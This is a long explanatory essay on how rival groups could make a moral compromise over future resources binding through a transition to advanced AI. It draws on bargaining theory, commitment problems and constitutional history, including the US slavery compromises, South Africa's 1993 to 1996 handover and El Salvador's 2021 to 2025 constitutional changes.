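# Making moral compromises binding across the transition to advanced AI

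## Moral compromise and the shift of power that advanced AI may bring

A moral compromise is an agreement between parties with different moral views, where each party judges the agreement better than no agreement by its own moral standards. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-run future, gives a small example. Annie cares a lot about recycling, and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both keep their moral views and think the deal makes the world better.

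People with rival moral views get along fairly well today, partly because health and wealth are useful under almost all of those views. Forethought expects this overlap to shrink as technology lets people build exactly what they value, with a life of maximum pleasure looking less and less like a life of maximally satisfied preferences. Groups that expect this divergence could agree in advance how to share the resources of the far future, potentially whole galaxies, and which rules will apply then.

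Two such groups might be Bloc A, which wants as many flourishing digital minds (minds that run on computer hardware rather than in a brain) as possible, and Bloc B, which wants most of space left untouched. If either bloc gets everything, the other loses nearly all it cares about. So they agree that each will take half the resources and that neither may create suffering minds anywhere.

The first term lets each bloc do as it likes on its own side of a line. The second limits what each bloc may do even there, because someone might create suffering minds as cheap labour or to extort concessions from a party that cannot bear their existence.

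"Better than no agreement" is a modest standard. It compares a deal with what a party would get if talks failed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that a strong rival can push that outcome well below what the party would have if the rival did not exist. Which deals count as compromises therefore depends on the balance of power, which AI may change.

### The transition and decisive advantage

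The transition is the period in which AI comes to do most economic, scientific and military work. Power may shift quickly during this period, partly because AI research is itself scientific work. A developer whose systems do this research well can use them to build better systems, which then do it better still. If this loop ran very fast, it would be an "intelligence explosion". *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the AI company Anthropic issued a report on June 4, 2026 on its own progress toward such "recursive self-improvement". In a fast loop, a short lead can become a wide one. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose argument appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

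The extreme form of such a lead is called a "decisive strategic advantage" in the literature. It means enough power for one party to get its way on everything that matters and to keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as superiority, in technology and otherwise, great enough for complete world domination. Later definitions put more weight on keeping the position. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make, and the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. Whether the advantage lasts matters a great deal for a compromise, because a party that expects its rival to recover in twenty years still has a selfish reason to honour its promises, while a party with a decisive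 advantage has none.

One way a lead in AI might grow into that kind of power is military. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) distinguishes two tiers of AI-enabled superweapon. Some, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's critical infrastructure, would give a state sweeping advantages but leave the rival's nuclear deterrent intact. Others would overturn the nuclear balance and give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, with every rival at its mercy.

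The other route is economic, and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines it. When two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays fixed. But once machines can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which yields more output, and its growth rate may then rise with its size. Forethought models this with a hyperbolic curve, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant common to all countries. Under that equation, a country that starts at twice its rival's size is three times as large as the rival when the rival has grown by a third, and six times as large when the rival has grown by two thirds.

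If the countries behind in AI pooled their economies through trade, the leader would need more than half of world output at the start to outgrow them. Other countries could also copy the leader's technology. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow everyone else, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The country could also lock in its dominance by seizing unclaimed resources in space, including solar energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

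The economic route makes a compromise hard to draft because the leader follows most of it without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The other side may therefore never see an act that it could call a breach.

Either route could fail. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a decisive military advantage would depend on undermining nuclear retaliation, and Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls superintelligence "not a given". A compromise still has to work if one party does gain a decisive advantage, because that is when the weaker party will most need it.

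### What the deal is worth before anyone has won

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a toy numerical example of such a bargain. The example is about the United States and China, but it also applies to the two blocs. Each bloc now holds 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each thinks it is equally likely to win or lose. Both are risk-averse, with utility equal to the base-10 logarithm of resources, so every tenfold increase adds the same utility.

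Winning then has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0, so a gamble at even odds has an expected utility of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. Each bloc would prefer any guaranteed share above 100 units to the gamble. An even split gives each bloc 5,000 units, fifty times that threshold, with a utility of about 3.7.

The odds may not stay even. If Bloc A's chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth 10^(4p) units to A and 10^(4(1−p)) units to B. Subtracting both amounts from the 10,000 units leaves the surplus that a deal can divide.

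| A's chance of winning | Worth of the gamble to A | Worth of the gamble to B | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Bloc A prefers an even split to the gamble until its chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. Above that, it prefers the gamble to an even split, though some other deal would still suit both blocs.

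This result depends heavily on the logarithm, which fits Bloc A imperfectly. A bloc that wants as many minds as possible may care about the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first. In that case it values the even-odds gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than a split at 5,000. Two things could still persuade it to sign. If the contest for dominance destroyed even one per cent of the prize, the gamble would drop to about 4,950 units, and A may also value the ban on suffering minds in its own right. The margin is still thin, and Forethought warns that gains from compromise look unlikely when the prevailing views all value resources in this linear way. The case for signing therefore ranges from overwhelming to slight, depending on how the blocs value resources, but the problem of keeping the deal arises either way.

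### The commitment problem

Suppose the blocs sign the deal when each is equally likely to come out ahead, and some years later Bloc A holds a decisive advantage. It has 5,000 units if it keeps the deal and 10,000 if it breaks it. The deal was valuable to A at the signing because it insured A against losing, but keeping it now means giving up 5,000 units for nothing in return. States usually honour agreements to protect their reputation and avoid sanctions, but neither reason applies to a party that nobody can hurt.

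A does not have to be greedy to break the deal. It sees the missing 5,000 units as flourishing minds that will never exist, so the conviction that led it to sign is now a reason to break the deal, unless its moral view also gives weight to promises. The ban is easier for a winner to keep than the split, because the winner gives up only whatever use it might have had for suffering minds. But Bloc B is no more able to enforce the ban than the split.

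This is a commitment problem. Both sides want a deal, but it fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot now rule that out. The classic treatment comes from the study of war. Because fighting harms both sides, there should always be some settlement that both would prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, asks why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. One of its answers is that states bluff and keep secrets. Another is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when neither side has secrets.

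In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize in every period, and one of them is about to grow stronger. The rising state can offer generous terms now but cannot bind itself to keep offering them, because its rival will later have to accept anything slightly better than a losing war. Suppose one period's prize is worth 1 and each later period counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, so the whole stream is worth 20. If the rising state will be certain to win any war from the next period on, the most its rival can get by waiting is this period's prize, worth 1. A war now, at even odds, is worth 10 to the rival minus its losses from fighting, so it does better to attack unless those losses would be 9 or more.

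In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind preventive war, first strikes, and quarrels over territory that is itself a source of military strength. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus a peaceful deal would save. For patient parties, the condition is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. A jump from even odds to certainty makes Δ one half, so no peaceful deal survives unless war would destroy at least a third of the prize. Bargaining is therefore most at risk when power shifts are large and rapid, as they may be in the transition to advanced AI.

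In these models, the inability to make binding promises also does harm before anyone breaks one. Bloc B can make the same calculations as Bloc A, so it can expect a breach and has reason to refuse the deal and race instead, or to attack while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the prospect of a strategic monopoly may push some leaders toward preventive action. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states that compete to build superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Bloc A therefore also loses if it cannot promise credibly, even if it would have kept its word.

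Fearon gives reasons to doubt that trust or repeated dealings could solve this. In the model, each state understands the other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. The distrust comes from the situation, which gives one party an incentive to renege. To show the limits of repeated dealings, Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer a peaceful life to an open gunfight. Tit-for-tat, or answering each betrayal in kind, doesn't help them, because whoever loses the first round is dead. A bloc whose rival has a decisive advantage is in much the same position.

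The timing makes things worse. The blocs have to strike the deal early, because it benefits both of them only while neither knows who will win. Forethought compares this to home insurance, which a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from agreeing to before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. But the larger obligation, for the winner to give up half of everything, comes due late, when both blocs know who has won and the loser can no longer respond to a breach.

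A deal is binding if a party will keep it, or cannot break it, even when breaking it would otherwise benefit that party. The two blocs would have to set up such a deal now, while neither is ahead, and it would have to hold Bloc A to 5,000 units and to the ban even once Bloc B can do nothing about a breach. There are four main candidates. The blocs could entrench the terms in a constitution, so that changing them is harder than changing ordinary law, or legally impossible. They could sign a treaty and find outside powers to guarantee it. They could build the terms into AI systems, either as agents that refuse to help breach the treaty or as a single system whose goal combines the aims of both blocs. Or they could inspect each other's systems and install penalties or locks that a breach triggers automatically.

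## What it takes for a promise to bind a party whose power grows

People who call a deal "binding" may mean any of four things. The deal may be legally valid. It may suit each side well enough that neither wants to leave it. The penalty for a breach may outweigh what a party would gain from it. Or a breach may be impossible because somebody has removed the means of committing one. These are hard to tell apart while the blocs are evenly matched, but the differences become clear once Bloc A holds a decisive advantage.

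Suppose the blocs ratify their split and give a court the power to hear disputes about it. Bloc A wins the contest for dominance, takes all 10,000 units and loses the court case. Bloc B still has only 1 unit, because nobody is strong enough to enforce the judgment. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, examines a similar puzzle inside a single state. It asks what makes constitutional limits hold when, for example, a popular president wants to do something that the constitution forbids but most voters support. Legal validity still has some use for the blocs. A may outgrow B without any hostile act, and a written clause that fixes the shares at half each would at least make that growth a breach.

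A deal needs no court to enforce it as long as keeping it is in each side's interest. But once A has won, keeping to the split is no longer in A's interest, and neither is keeping the ban if A ever finds a use for suffering minds.

A penalty could hold A to both terms if it outweighs the gain from a breach and still applies to A after A has won. Most of the difficulty is in meeting both conditions at once.

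A safeguard can make a breach impossible for one person but leave it easy for another. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) mentions trucks with signs warning thieves that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock. Threatening the driver is then pointless, although the trucking company can presumably still open the lock. Similarly, a device that stops Bloc A's generals from seizing B's half doesn't protect B from A's government if the government can switch it off.

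### The power to bind oneself

The central idea of Schelling's essay on haggling is that a party can gain by giving up some of its own freedom. Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows this and holds out for more. The buyer then irrevocably bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

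Bloc A could use the same device to make its promise credible, by agreeing to pay an outsider a large forfeit if it ever took more than half of the resources. Schelling points out that such a commitment gives up flexibility needlessly unless the other side can see and understand it. He also notes that the bet is weak because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. The third party has reason to accept, since it will collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

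This weakness is worse for the blocs because the party bound by the commitment is the one that will want to escape it. Suppose the forfeit is 6,000 units. While the contract stands, A keeps the deal and the outsider collects nothing. If the outsider accepts 2,000 units to cancel the contract, A can break the deal and still come out 3,000 units ahead, so both gain at Bloc B's expense. Schelling's remedy is to make bets with many people, so that renegotiating with all of them is too difficult. This helps only if A cannot ignore them all.

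### Five devices for making a promise credible

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, classify the ways in which a state could commit itself not to abuse a decisive advantage. Their case is the United States, which might want to reassure adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, so that they do not attack it first. Four of their devices are "costly signals", which either reveal a state's intentions or change its incentives by means of a cost. The other is a foreclosure guarantee, a step taken now that removes the option of breaking the promise later. For Bloc A, the five might look like this:

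| Device | When A pays | Does A avoid or recover the cost by keeping the deal? | Possible form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | After a breach | Yes | A public pledge that stakes A's reputation |
| Sunk cost | At the signing | No | Heavy spending on a gesture of goodwill |
| Instalment cost | In later years | No | Upkeep of a joint monitoring station |
| Reducible cost | At the signing | Yes | A deposit that A gets back for good conduct |
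| Foreclosure guarantee | No penalty involved | A breach is no longer possible | AI systems that cannot design the weapons A would need |

The buyer's bet in Schelling's example is a case of tying hands. Sunk and instalment costs often occur together. A country that builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend its host pays a sunk cost for construction, then instalments for maintenance each year. The standard example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter. A government pays for shelters up front and recovers part of the cost through lower losses if war comes, so building them suggests that it is willing to fight. Patell and Guest reverse this, so that a state recovers its payment by staying peaceful.

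The American promise is easier to keep than the deal between the blocs. In the paper's model, a restrained state gives up nothing by leaving its rivals alone, because it gains nothing from abusing its advantage. Even a restrained Bloc A, however, would have to give up 5,000 units it could use for purposes it believes in. A device that fails for the American promise will therefore probably fail for the blocs too, and one that works for the American promise may still be too weak for the blocs.

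### Why an aggressive party will pay to look restrained

Patell and Guest show with a simple model that sunk costs do not work as a signal of restraint, although they can signal resolve in an ordinary crisis. A state that mobilises its troops spends resources that a less determined state might not, so its rival learns something about its resolve. Spending heavily to prove good intentions does not distinguish a sincere party from an insincere one in the same way.

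The model has three steps. First, a state that knows whether it is restrained or aggressive chooses how much to spend on a signal. Its rival then sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would reduce each side's payoff by c. If there is no war, the first state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one.

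Now let the signal be a sunk cost, m. An aggressive state ends up with V − m if it exploits its advantage and −m if it does not. The difference is V, however large m is, so the payment has no effect on what the state does later. Nor does the payment show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state is willing to pay more. A restrained state will pay at most c to avoid a war, while an aggressive state will pay up to V + c to avoid a war and then exploit its advantage.

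In the running example, V is 5,000 units. Suppose a preventive war at even odds would destroy a tenth of the prize. If the blocs value every unit equally, each expects about 4,500 units from the war, 500 fewer than from the split, so c is 500. A restrained Bloc A would spend up to 500 units to prove its sincerity, while an aggressive one would spend up to 5,500. Any level of spending that deters an aggressive A would also deter a restrained one, so Bloc B learns nothing when A spends the units. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since A owes them whether it keeps the deal or breaks it.

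When A ties its hands, it incurs the penalty m only if it breaks the deal. An aggressive A gets V − m from breaking the deal and 0 from keeping it, so it keeps the deal whenever m is at least V. The same condition applies to reducible costs. A penalty of this size restrains both types, so Bloc B does not need to know which type it faces.

Patell and Guest find one situation in which tying hands would expose an aggressor. Some aggressive states may fear that a rival will overtake them if they don't use their advantage. If such a state fears this at least as much as war, and the forfeit is at least V + c (5,500 units here), it would rather fight at once than sign. Bloc B would then learn that A is an aggressor, but only by ending up at war with it.

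### The size of the forfeit

Bloc A would gain 5,000 units by breaching the even split, so a forfeit that A is certain to pay must be at least that large to deter a breach. Each bloc owns only 10 units when they sign, so even if A handed over everything it had, this would cover only 0.2% of what it could later gain from a breach. Escrow does not remove this limit because, as Forethought notes, it cannot hold wealth that a party does not yet have.

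Penalties that look enormous today may become trivial to a party that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Reputation does little to restrain a party that no other state can hurt. It may also do little at home, since A's voters may not want to punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a rival, particularly if the voters profit from the breach. Patell and Guest think some reputational penalty would remain, though probably too little to make a promise credible by itself.

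The blocs could instead define the forfeit as a share of future wealth. Half of what A owns after a breach would be 5,000 units, which is just enough. But someone would then have to take those units from a party with a decisive advantage, and anyone able to do that could have enforced the original split. A forfeit that A hands over in advance would avoid this problem, but it would be too small.

The forfeit must be larger if A might escape it. If the chance of collecting it is 50 per cent, it must be 10,000 units, which is everything A would own. The chance of collection needed to keep A to the deal depends on how A values resources. Suppose the worst possible penalty would leave A with 1 unit. If A values every unit equally, it will keep the deal only if the chance of that penalty is at least about 50 per cent. If A's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, a chance of about 7.5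 per cent is enough, because doubling its wealth adds only 0.3 to its utility, while losing nearly everything subtracts 4. A bloc that wants as many minds as possible is more likely to resemble the first case, which is worse for Bloc B.

### When the party that promised is not the party that decides

A state's type can change, though models of signalling usually assume it is fixed. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift problem". New leaders replace the ones who signed, and leaders who stay in office may come to want different things. Power itself may corrupt them. No official has ever held a decisive advantage of this kind, so a rival has no comparable record to judge by and may assume the worst.

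Bloc B could therefore be right to trust everyone who now governs Bloc A and still lose its half. Twenty years later, A's leaders might see B's untouched galaxies as an appalling waste and the original signatories as naive.

A long record of honest dealing does not settle whether a party will keep its promises as its power grows. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might make promises to one another, observes that when stakes rise over time, most agents prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they do later. One reader replied that if everyone knew this, dishonest agents would have less reason to build a good record, so a good record would be somewhat better evidence of honesty. That is a fair point about judging an agent's present character from its record, but it does not help B if A's character changes later.

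The story of Ulysses is partly about this problem. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The man who asked them to tie him up and the man who later begs for release have equal authority over the crew. Elster (2000), in a book also called *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes Spinoza's answer that a king's fundamental laws are his permanent decrees, so his ministers obey him when they refuse an order that contradicts those laws. Spinoza adds that Ulysses thanked his comrades afterwards.

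Bloc A's later leaders may feel no such gratitude, since they may never have agreed to be bound. Elster once treated constitutions as self-binding, but moved away from that view under the influence of the historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster calls this too stark but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He notes that Ulysses bound himself but also put wax in his rowers' ears. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* calls the whole analogy "abortive".

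Seip's remark doesn't rule out a moral compromise at the signing, because each bloc can accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on the other. But A's future leaders will live under limits that other people chose, after the benefit A got in exchange has gone. They will also find it easier to escape those limits than Ulysses did, whose crew could leave him tied up. Once A has a decisive advantage, it will be stronger than anyone who might enforce the compromise.

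In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from attacking only if p ≤ c/L, where p is the chance that a restrained party turns aggressive, c is the rival's cost of war, and L is the rival's loss if that party exploits its advantage. With the figures used above, c is 500 and L is 4,999, so Bloc B, the rival, will accept a risk of up to about 10 per cent. If B has logarithmic utility, the limit rises to about 47 per cent, because a war at even odds would also carry a large chance of losing almost everything.

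B may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible at all, or that A will be the one to get it. Patell and Guest argue that such doubts make reassurance much easier, since a weak device may be enough to keep a rival from attacking. Forethought argues more generally that an attractive deal is worth signing even if it might fall apart. Both arguments explain why B might sign, but neither gives A a reason to keep the deal once the doubts have gone and it has won. A promise can therefore be credible enough to prevent a war and still not be binding.

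A large enough forfeit would protect the agreement from a change of leaders, because it would deter even aggressive successors from breaking it. But the signatories cannot know how large the forfeit must be. It has to exceed the value that the most aggressive future government would place on a breach, and a government that hated Bloc B might give up more than 5,000 units to ruin it.

### Removing the option

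A foreclosure guarantee avoids both problems in principle, because it does not depend on a penalty that growth can make trivial or on intentions that can change. Patell and Guest describe two forms of it for AI. A state could ensure that its systems lack the abilities that would lead to a decisive advantage, such as the ability to design radically new weapons. Or it could build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them against other states, even when their operators ask.

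Either form would have to cover a great deal. An AI system that does ordinary science may produce discoveries that people can turn into weapons without its help. It may also help build the next generation of AI, so a guarantee that covers only the present generation will soon be out of date. Bloc A might also outgrow B through peaceful investment, which a guarantee against weapons would not prevent. Removing every way for A to take B's half could mean giving up much of the growth that made the deal attractive.

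The blocs would also have to act early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists power-sharing agreements among the solutions that are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion starts.

### Three tests

The same three questions apply to constitutions, treaties, AI agents, merged objectives and automatic penalties. Before they sign, the blocs must answer each question about the world after Bloc A has won.

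**Who could undo the device?** The answer has to include A's future leaders, any AI systems they build later, and outsiders they could pay or threaten. If A can undo the device alone, B is relying on A's goodwill. If A needs the consent of others, B's protection depends on whether those others could still refuse.

The cost of undoing the device, including any penalty A could not escape, must exceed A's gain from a breach, which is 5,000 units for the even split. A cost that looks prohibitive at the signing may later be too small to deter A. Replacing every AI system that enforces the deal might cost 50 units, which is five times everything A owns today but only 1 per cent of what A would gain.

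Bloc B needs to know that the device will hold before it gives up its own chance of winning. Even a perfect device will not stop B from racing or attacking if B cannot inspect it. For a guarantee built into AI, Patell and Guest say B would have to confirm both that the systems it knows about have the promised limits and that A has no powerful systems hidden elsewhere. Both claims are hard to check, and the second might require B to track large amounts of computing power inside A's territory.

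## Writing a compromise into a constitution

If the two blocs lived under one government, as rival parties or as regions of a federation, they could write the even split and the ban on suffering minds into its constitution and protect both clauses from later majorities.

The most common safeguard is to require a supermajority for amendments. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two thirds of each house of Congress and then three quarters of the states. This protects a minority only while it is large enough to block a vote. Suppose two blocs start with equal populations and seats are proportional to population. Bloc A will hold two thirds of the seats once it is twice as large as Bloc B, and three quarters once it is three times as large. If digital minds can vote, a bloc that wants as many of them as possible to exist will reach these thresholds just by acting on its values.

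A veto for a named group does not depend on how many members it has. Under Article V of the US Constitution, which governs amendments, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The Southern politician John C. Calhoun wanted a much stronger veto for the slaveholding states, with one president from the North and one from the South, either of whom could block a national law. A veto would let Bloc B stop a change to the terms, but it would not help if Bloc A occupied B's half without passing a law.

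Drafters can also declare a clause unamendable, as Germany's Basic Law of 1949 does for human dignity and the federal structure. They have to protect the declaration itself too, or a later majority can repeal it and then the clause. Finally, courts may strike down amendments. India's Supreme Court held in 1973 that Parliament may amend the constitution but not destroy its "basic structure", and in 2015 it struck down an amendment that would have changed how India appoints its judges.

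### Why the powerful would obey

All four devices are words on paper, and a party with enough power can ignore them. Thomas Hobbes thought that no law could bind a sovereign, because whoever can repeal a law can free himself from it. Daryl Levinson's *Parchment and Politics* calls this logic "still compelling" but not conclusive.

Lawyers usually answer that courts will enforce the constitution, which works only if people with armies obey judges, and they have not always done so. After the Federalist Party lost the US election of 1800, it tried to keep some power through the judiciary. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans repealed the act that had reorganised the courts, began impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into submission.

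The political scientist Barry Weingast has a better answer, which starts from the fact that no ruler governs alone. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), he treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler who violates rights will fall if enough people resist together, but anyone who resists alone will suffer for nothing. People also disagree about what counts as a violation. A constitution can help by specifying in advance which acts everyone should resist, and a ruler who expects that resistance has reason to avoid those acts.

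An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose Bloc A's president orders the army to seize B's half. An officer who refuses while most others obey will go to prison, which she counts as a loss of 8. If she obeys while most others refuse, she will face trial later, which she counts as a loss of 2. She does better to refuse only if she thinks the chance that most others will refuse is above 80 per cent. A clause that plainly forbids the order can raise her estimate above that threshold, because she knows that the other officers have read it too.

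A constitution's text does not have to come from a state with a monopoly of force. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) describes law as an equilibrium that ordinary people can maintain by refusing to cooperate with those who break the rules, provided the rules are clear, stable and public enough for everyone to punish the same acts.

Weingast's model also has a bad outcome, in which the ruler harms one group and keeps the support of another. Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. Charles II had suppressed the Whigs with Tory help. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties joined to remove him in 1688, then wrote down which royal acts both would oppose. A breach of the blocs' deal looks much more like Charles's reign than James's, because seizing B's half would harm B and enrich A's supporters, who would also be the people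 best placed to stop it.

Levinson gives several other reasons why political arrangements last. Parties that expect to take turns in power may accept limits while in office because they will want their opponents to face the same limits later. People build careers, businesses and alliances around existing institutions, so they would lose from any change. Institutions can also create their own supporters, since people who have just gained the right to vote will not vote to give it up.

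A decisive advantage weakens all of these. Bloc A no longer expects to be out of power, so it won't need the limits later. Careers and businesses built around the deal may be worth a lot to the people who have them and still be trivial compared with 5,000 units. Defenders of the deal inside A might do more to preserve it. The blocs could fund a large agency, staffed by A's citizens, to look after the untouched half of space. Its staff would want to keep their jobs and might believe in the deal, but they could defend it only as long as A's leaders needed their votes or their work.

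In a reply to Levinson, the legal scholar Josh Chafetz argues that material interest only partly explains why people obey constitutions, because they also feel a moral duty to accept what the community has decided. This matters for blocs with moral aims. If A's members think that breaking a solemn agreement is wrong, they may comply with the text even when they have no other reason to. But this duty protects B less if A's majority comes to see itself as the community.

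### The American bargain over slavery

James Madison, the main designer of the US Constitution, thought written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. He preferred to distribute power so that threatened groups could protect themselves. Levinson finds it plausible that such structures outlast written rights, though nobody has properly shown it. If so, Bloc B should ask for half the seats on the body that controls space launches before it asks for a clause promising it half of space.

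White Southerners followed Madison's reasoning when they bargained over slavery. The people they enslaved, almost four million by 1860, had no say in the bargain. Both parties may prefer a compromise to no agreement even though it does terrible harm to people outside it.

One term of the bargain barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V protected that clause from amendment until the same year. The clause lasted its full term. In March 1807 Jefferson signed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed one. This haste suggests that the clause had been stopping a majority from banning the trade sooner, although most states had already banned it themselves.

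Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed, because nobody yet knows how best to use space or what rights to give AI systems. It quotes Jefferson, who thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Expiry dates are a sensible precaution against locking in a mistake, but if the blocs' compromise came up for renewal after A had won, A would decide whether to keep it.

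The South's main protection was the Senate, where every state has two votes. Southern leaders had expected their population to grow faster than the North's, which would have given them control of the House of Representatives as well. Instead, the North grew faster, and by the late 1850s it had more than twice as many white inhabitants. Weingast (2002), in *Institutions and Political Commitment*, a manuscript whose main argument he had published in 1998, claims that an informal rule kept the number of free and slave states equal, so that each section could veto national laws. The numbers first balanced in 1796, at eight states each, and Congress then admitted new states in pairs. Levinson dates the rule later, to the Missouri Compromise of 1820, which paired Missouri with Maine and banned slavery in the western territories north of a set line.

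Between 1846 and 1849 the House repeatedly passed the Wilmot Proviso, which would have kept slavery out of the land taken from Mexico, but Southern senators used their veto to block it.

Then the supply of new slave states ran out. Gold drew settlers to California, and when Congress admitted it as a free state in 1850, no slave territory was ready to join alongside it. This gave the free states a lead of sixteen to fifteen. The Missouri line was only a statute, and in 1854 an ordinary majority repealed it, this time to the advantage of slaveholders, who hoped to make Kansas a slave state but failed. Minnesota and Oregon entered as free states in 1858 and 1859, and the South permanently lost its veto.

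Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed. Weingast points out that Lincoln might well have kept his word but could not commit the next president to it. This is the problem of changing leaders that Patell and Guest describe, and eleven slave states seceded in response to it. In March 1861, after seven of them had left, Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred any later amendment from abolishing slavery in the states. The offer did not bring the seven states back. The North won the war that followed and wrote the abolition of slavery into the Constitution in 1865.

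By Weingast's dating, the balance lasted 54 years, through a large shift in population, because it gave the weaker side a power that did not depend on population. But that power did depend on a supply of land where slavery was profitable, which nobody could guarantee. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that by about 1800 American democracy could sustain itself on every issue except slavery. That is discouraging for the blocs, because their disagreement, like the one over slavery, is about what may be done to minds.

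### Handing over power in South Africa and El Salvador

South Africa is a more hopeful precedent because both sides could see the shift of power coming. In 1993 the white minority government and the African National Congress (ANC) knew that the first election open to all adults would put the ANC in charge. They agreed on an interim constitution with 34 principles that the final constitution would have to satisfy, as judged by a new Constitutional Court.

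The ANC won about 63 per cent of the vote in April 1994. Two years later the elected assembly adopted a final text, but in September 1996 the court refused to certify it. The judges found, among other faults, that the text gave the provinces too little power and did not protect the bill of rights firmly enough against amendment. The assembly revised it, and the court approved the new version that December.

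The ANC had just won power, yet it accepted a court's ruling based on terms it had agreed with the losers. It gave up little by accepting the changes, and its advantage, though large, was far from decisive. White South Africans still held much of the wealth and many senior posts in the army and civil service, and the new government needed their cooperation. The ANC also fell just short of the two thirds of the assembly that it needed to adopt a constitution alone.

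The 34 principles were also temporary, protecting the deal only during the handover. They governed the drafting of the constitution, and the court held that once it had certified a text, nobody could later challenge that text for failing to comply with them. Since then, Parliament has been able to amend the constitution by following the constitution's own procedures.

El Salvador's 1983 constitution had stronger protection on paper. It barred presidents from serving consecutive terms and prohibited amendments to the principle of alternation in the presidency. In May 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party took control of a new Legislative Assembly with a two-thirds majority. On its first day, the Assembly dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. That September their replacements ruled that Bukele could stand for a second consecutive term, and in February 2024 he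 won it with about 85 per cent of the vote.

The Assembly then changed the constitution's text as well. Amendments had needed the approval of two successive legislatures, with an election in between. In January 2025 the Assembly gave itself the power to pass an amendment on its own with a three-quarters vote, and on 31 July it abolished the limit on re-election by 57 votes to 3.

Bukele's party had enough votes to meet a supermajority requirement, new judges to interpret the ban, and a public that mostly approved. In Weingast's terms, the text still marked the limit, but too few people wanted to defend it. A popular government in Bloc A could take B's half in the same way, with a court approving every step.

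### How long constitutions last

South Africa and El Salvador might both be unusual, so a larger sample is useful. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) recorded every new, interim or reinstated constitution they could find in independent states from 1789 to 2006. They counted a constitution as ended when somebody suspended it, or replaced it without following its own amendment procedure. Of 792 constitutional systems, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended and 192 were still in force.

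Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, estimate that half of constitutions die by the age of nineteen. Democratic constitutions do no better, with a half-life of sixteen years according to Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*. If a constitution had an even chance of surviving each span of nineteen years, its chance of lasting a century would be under 3 per cent. The blocs are trying to divide galaxies, which may take far longer than a century to reach.

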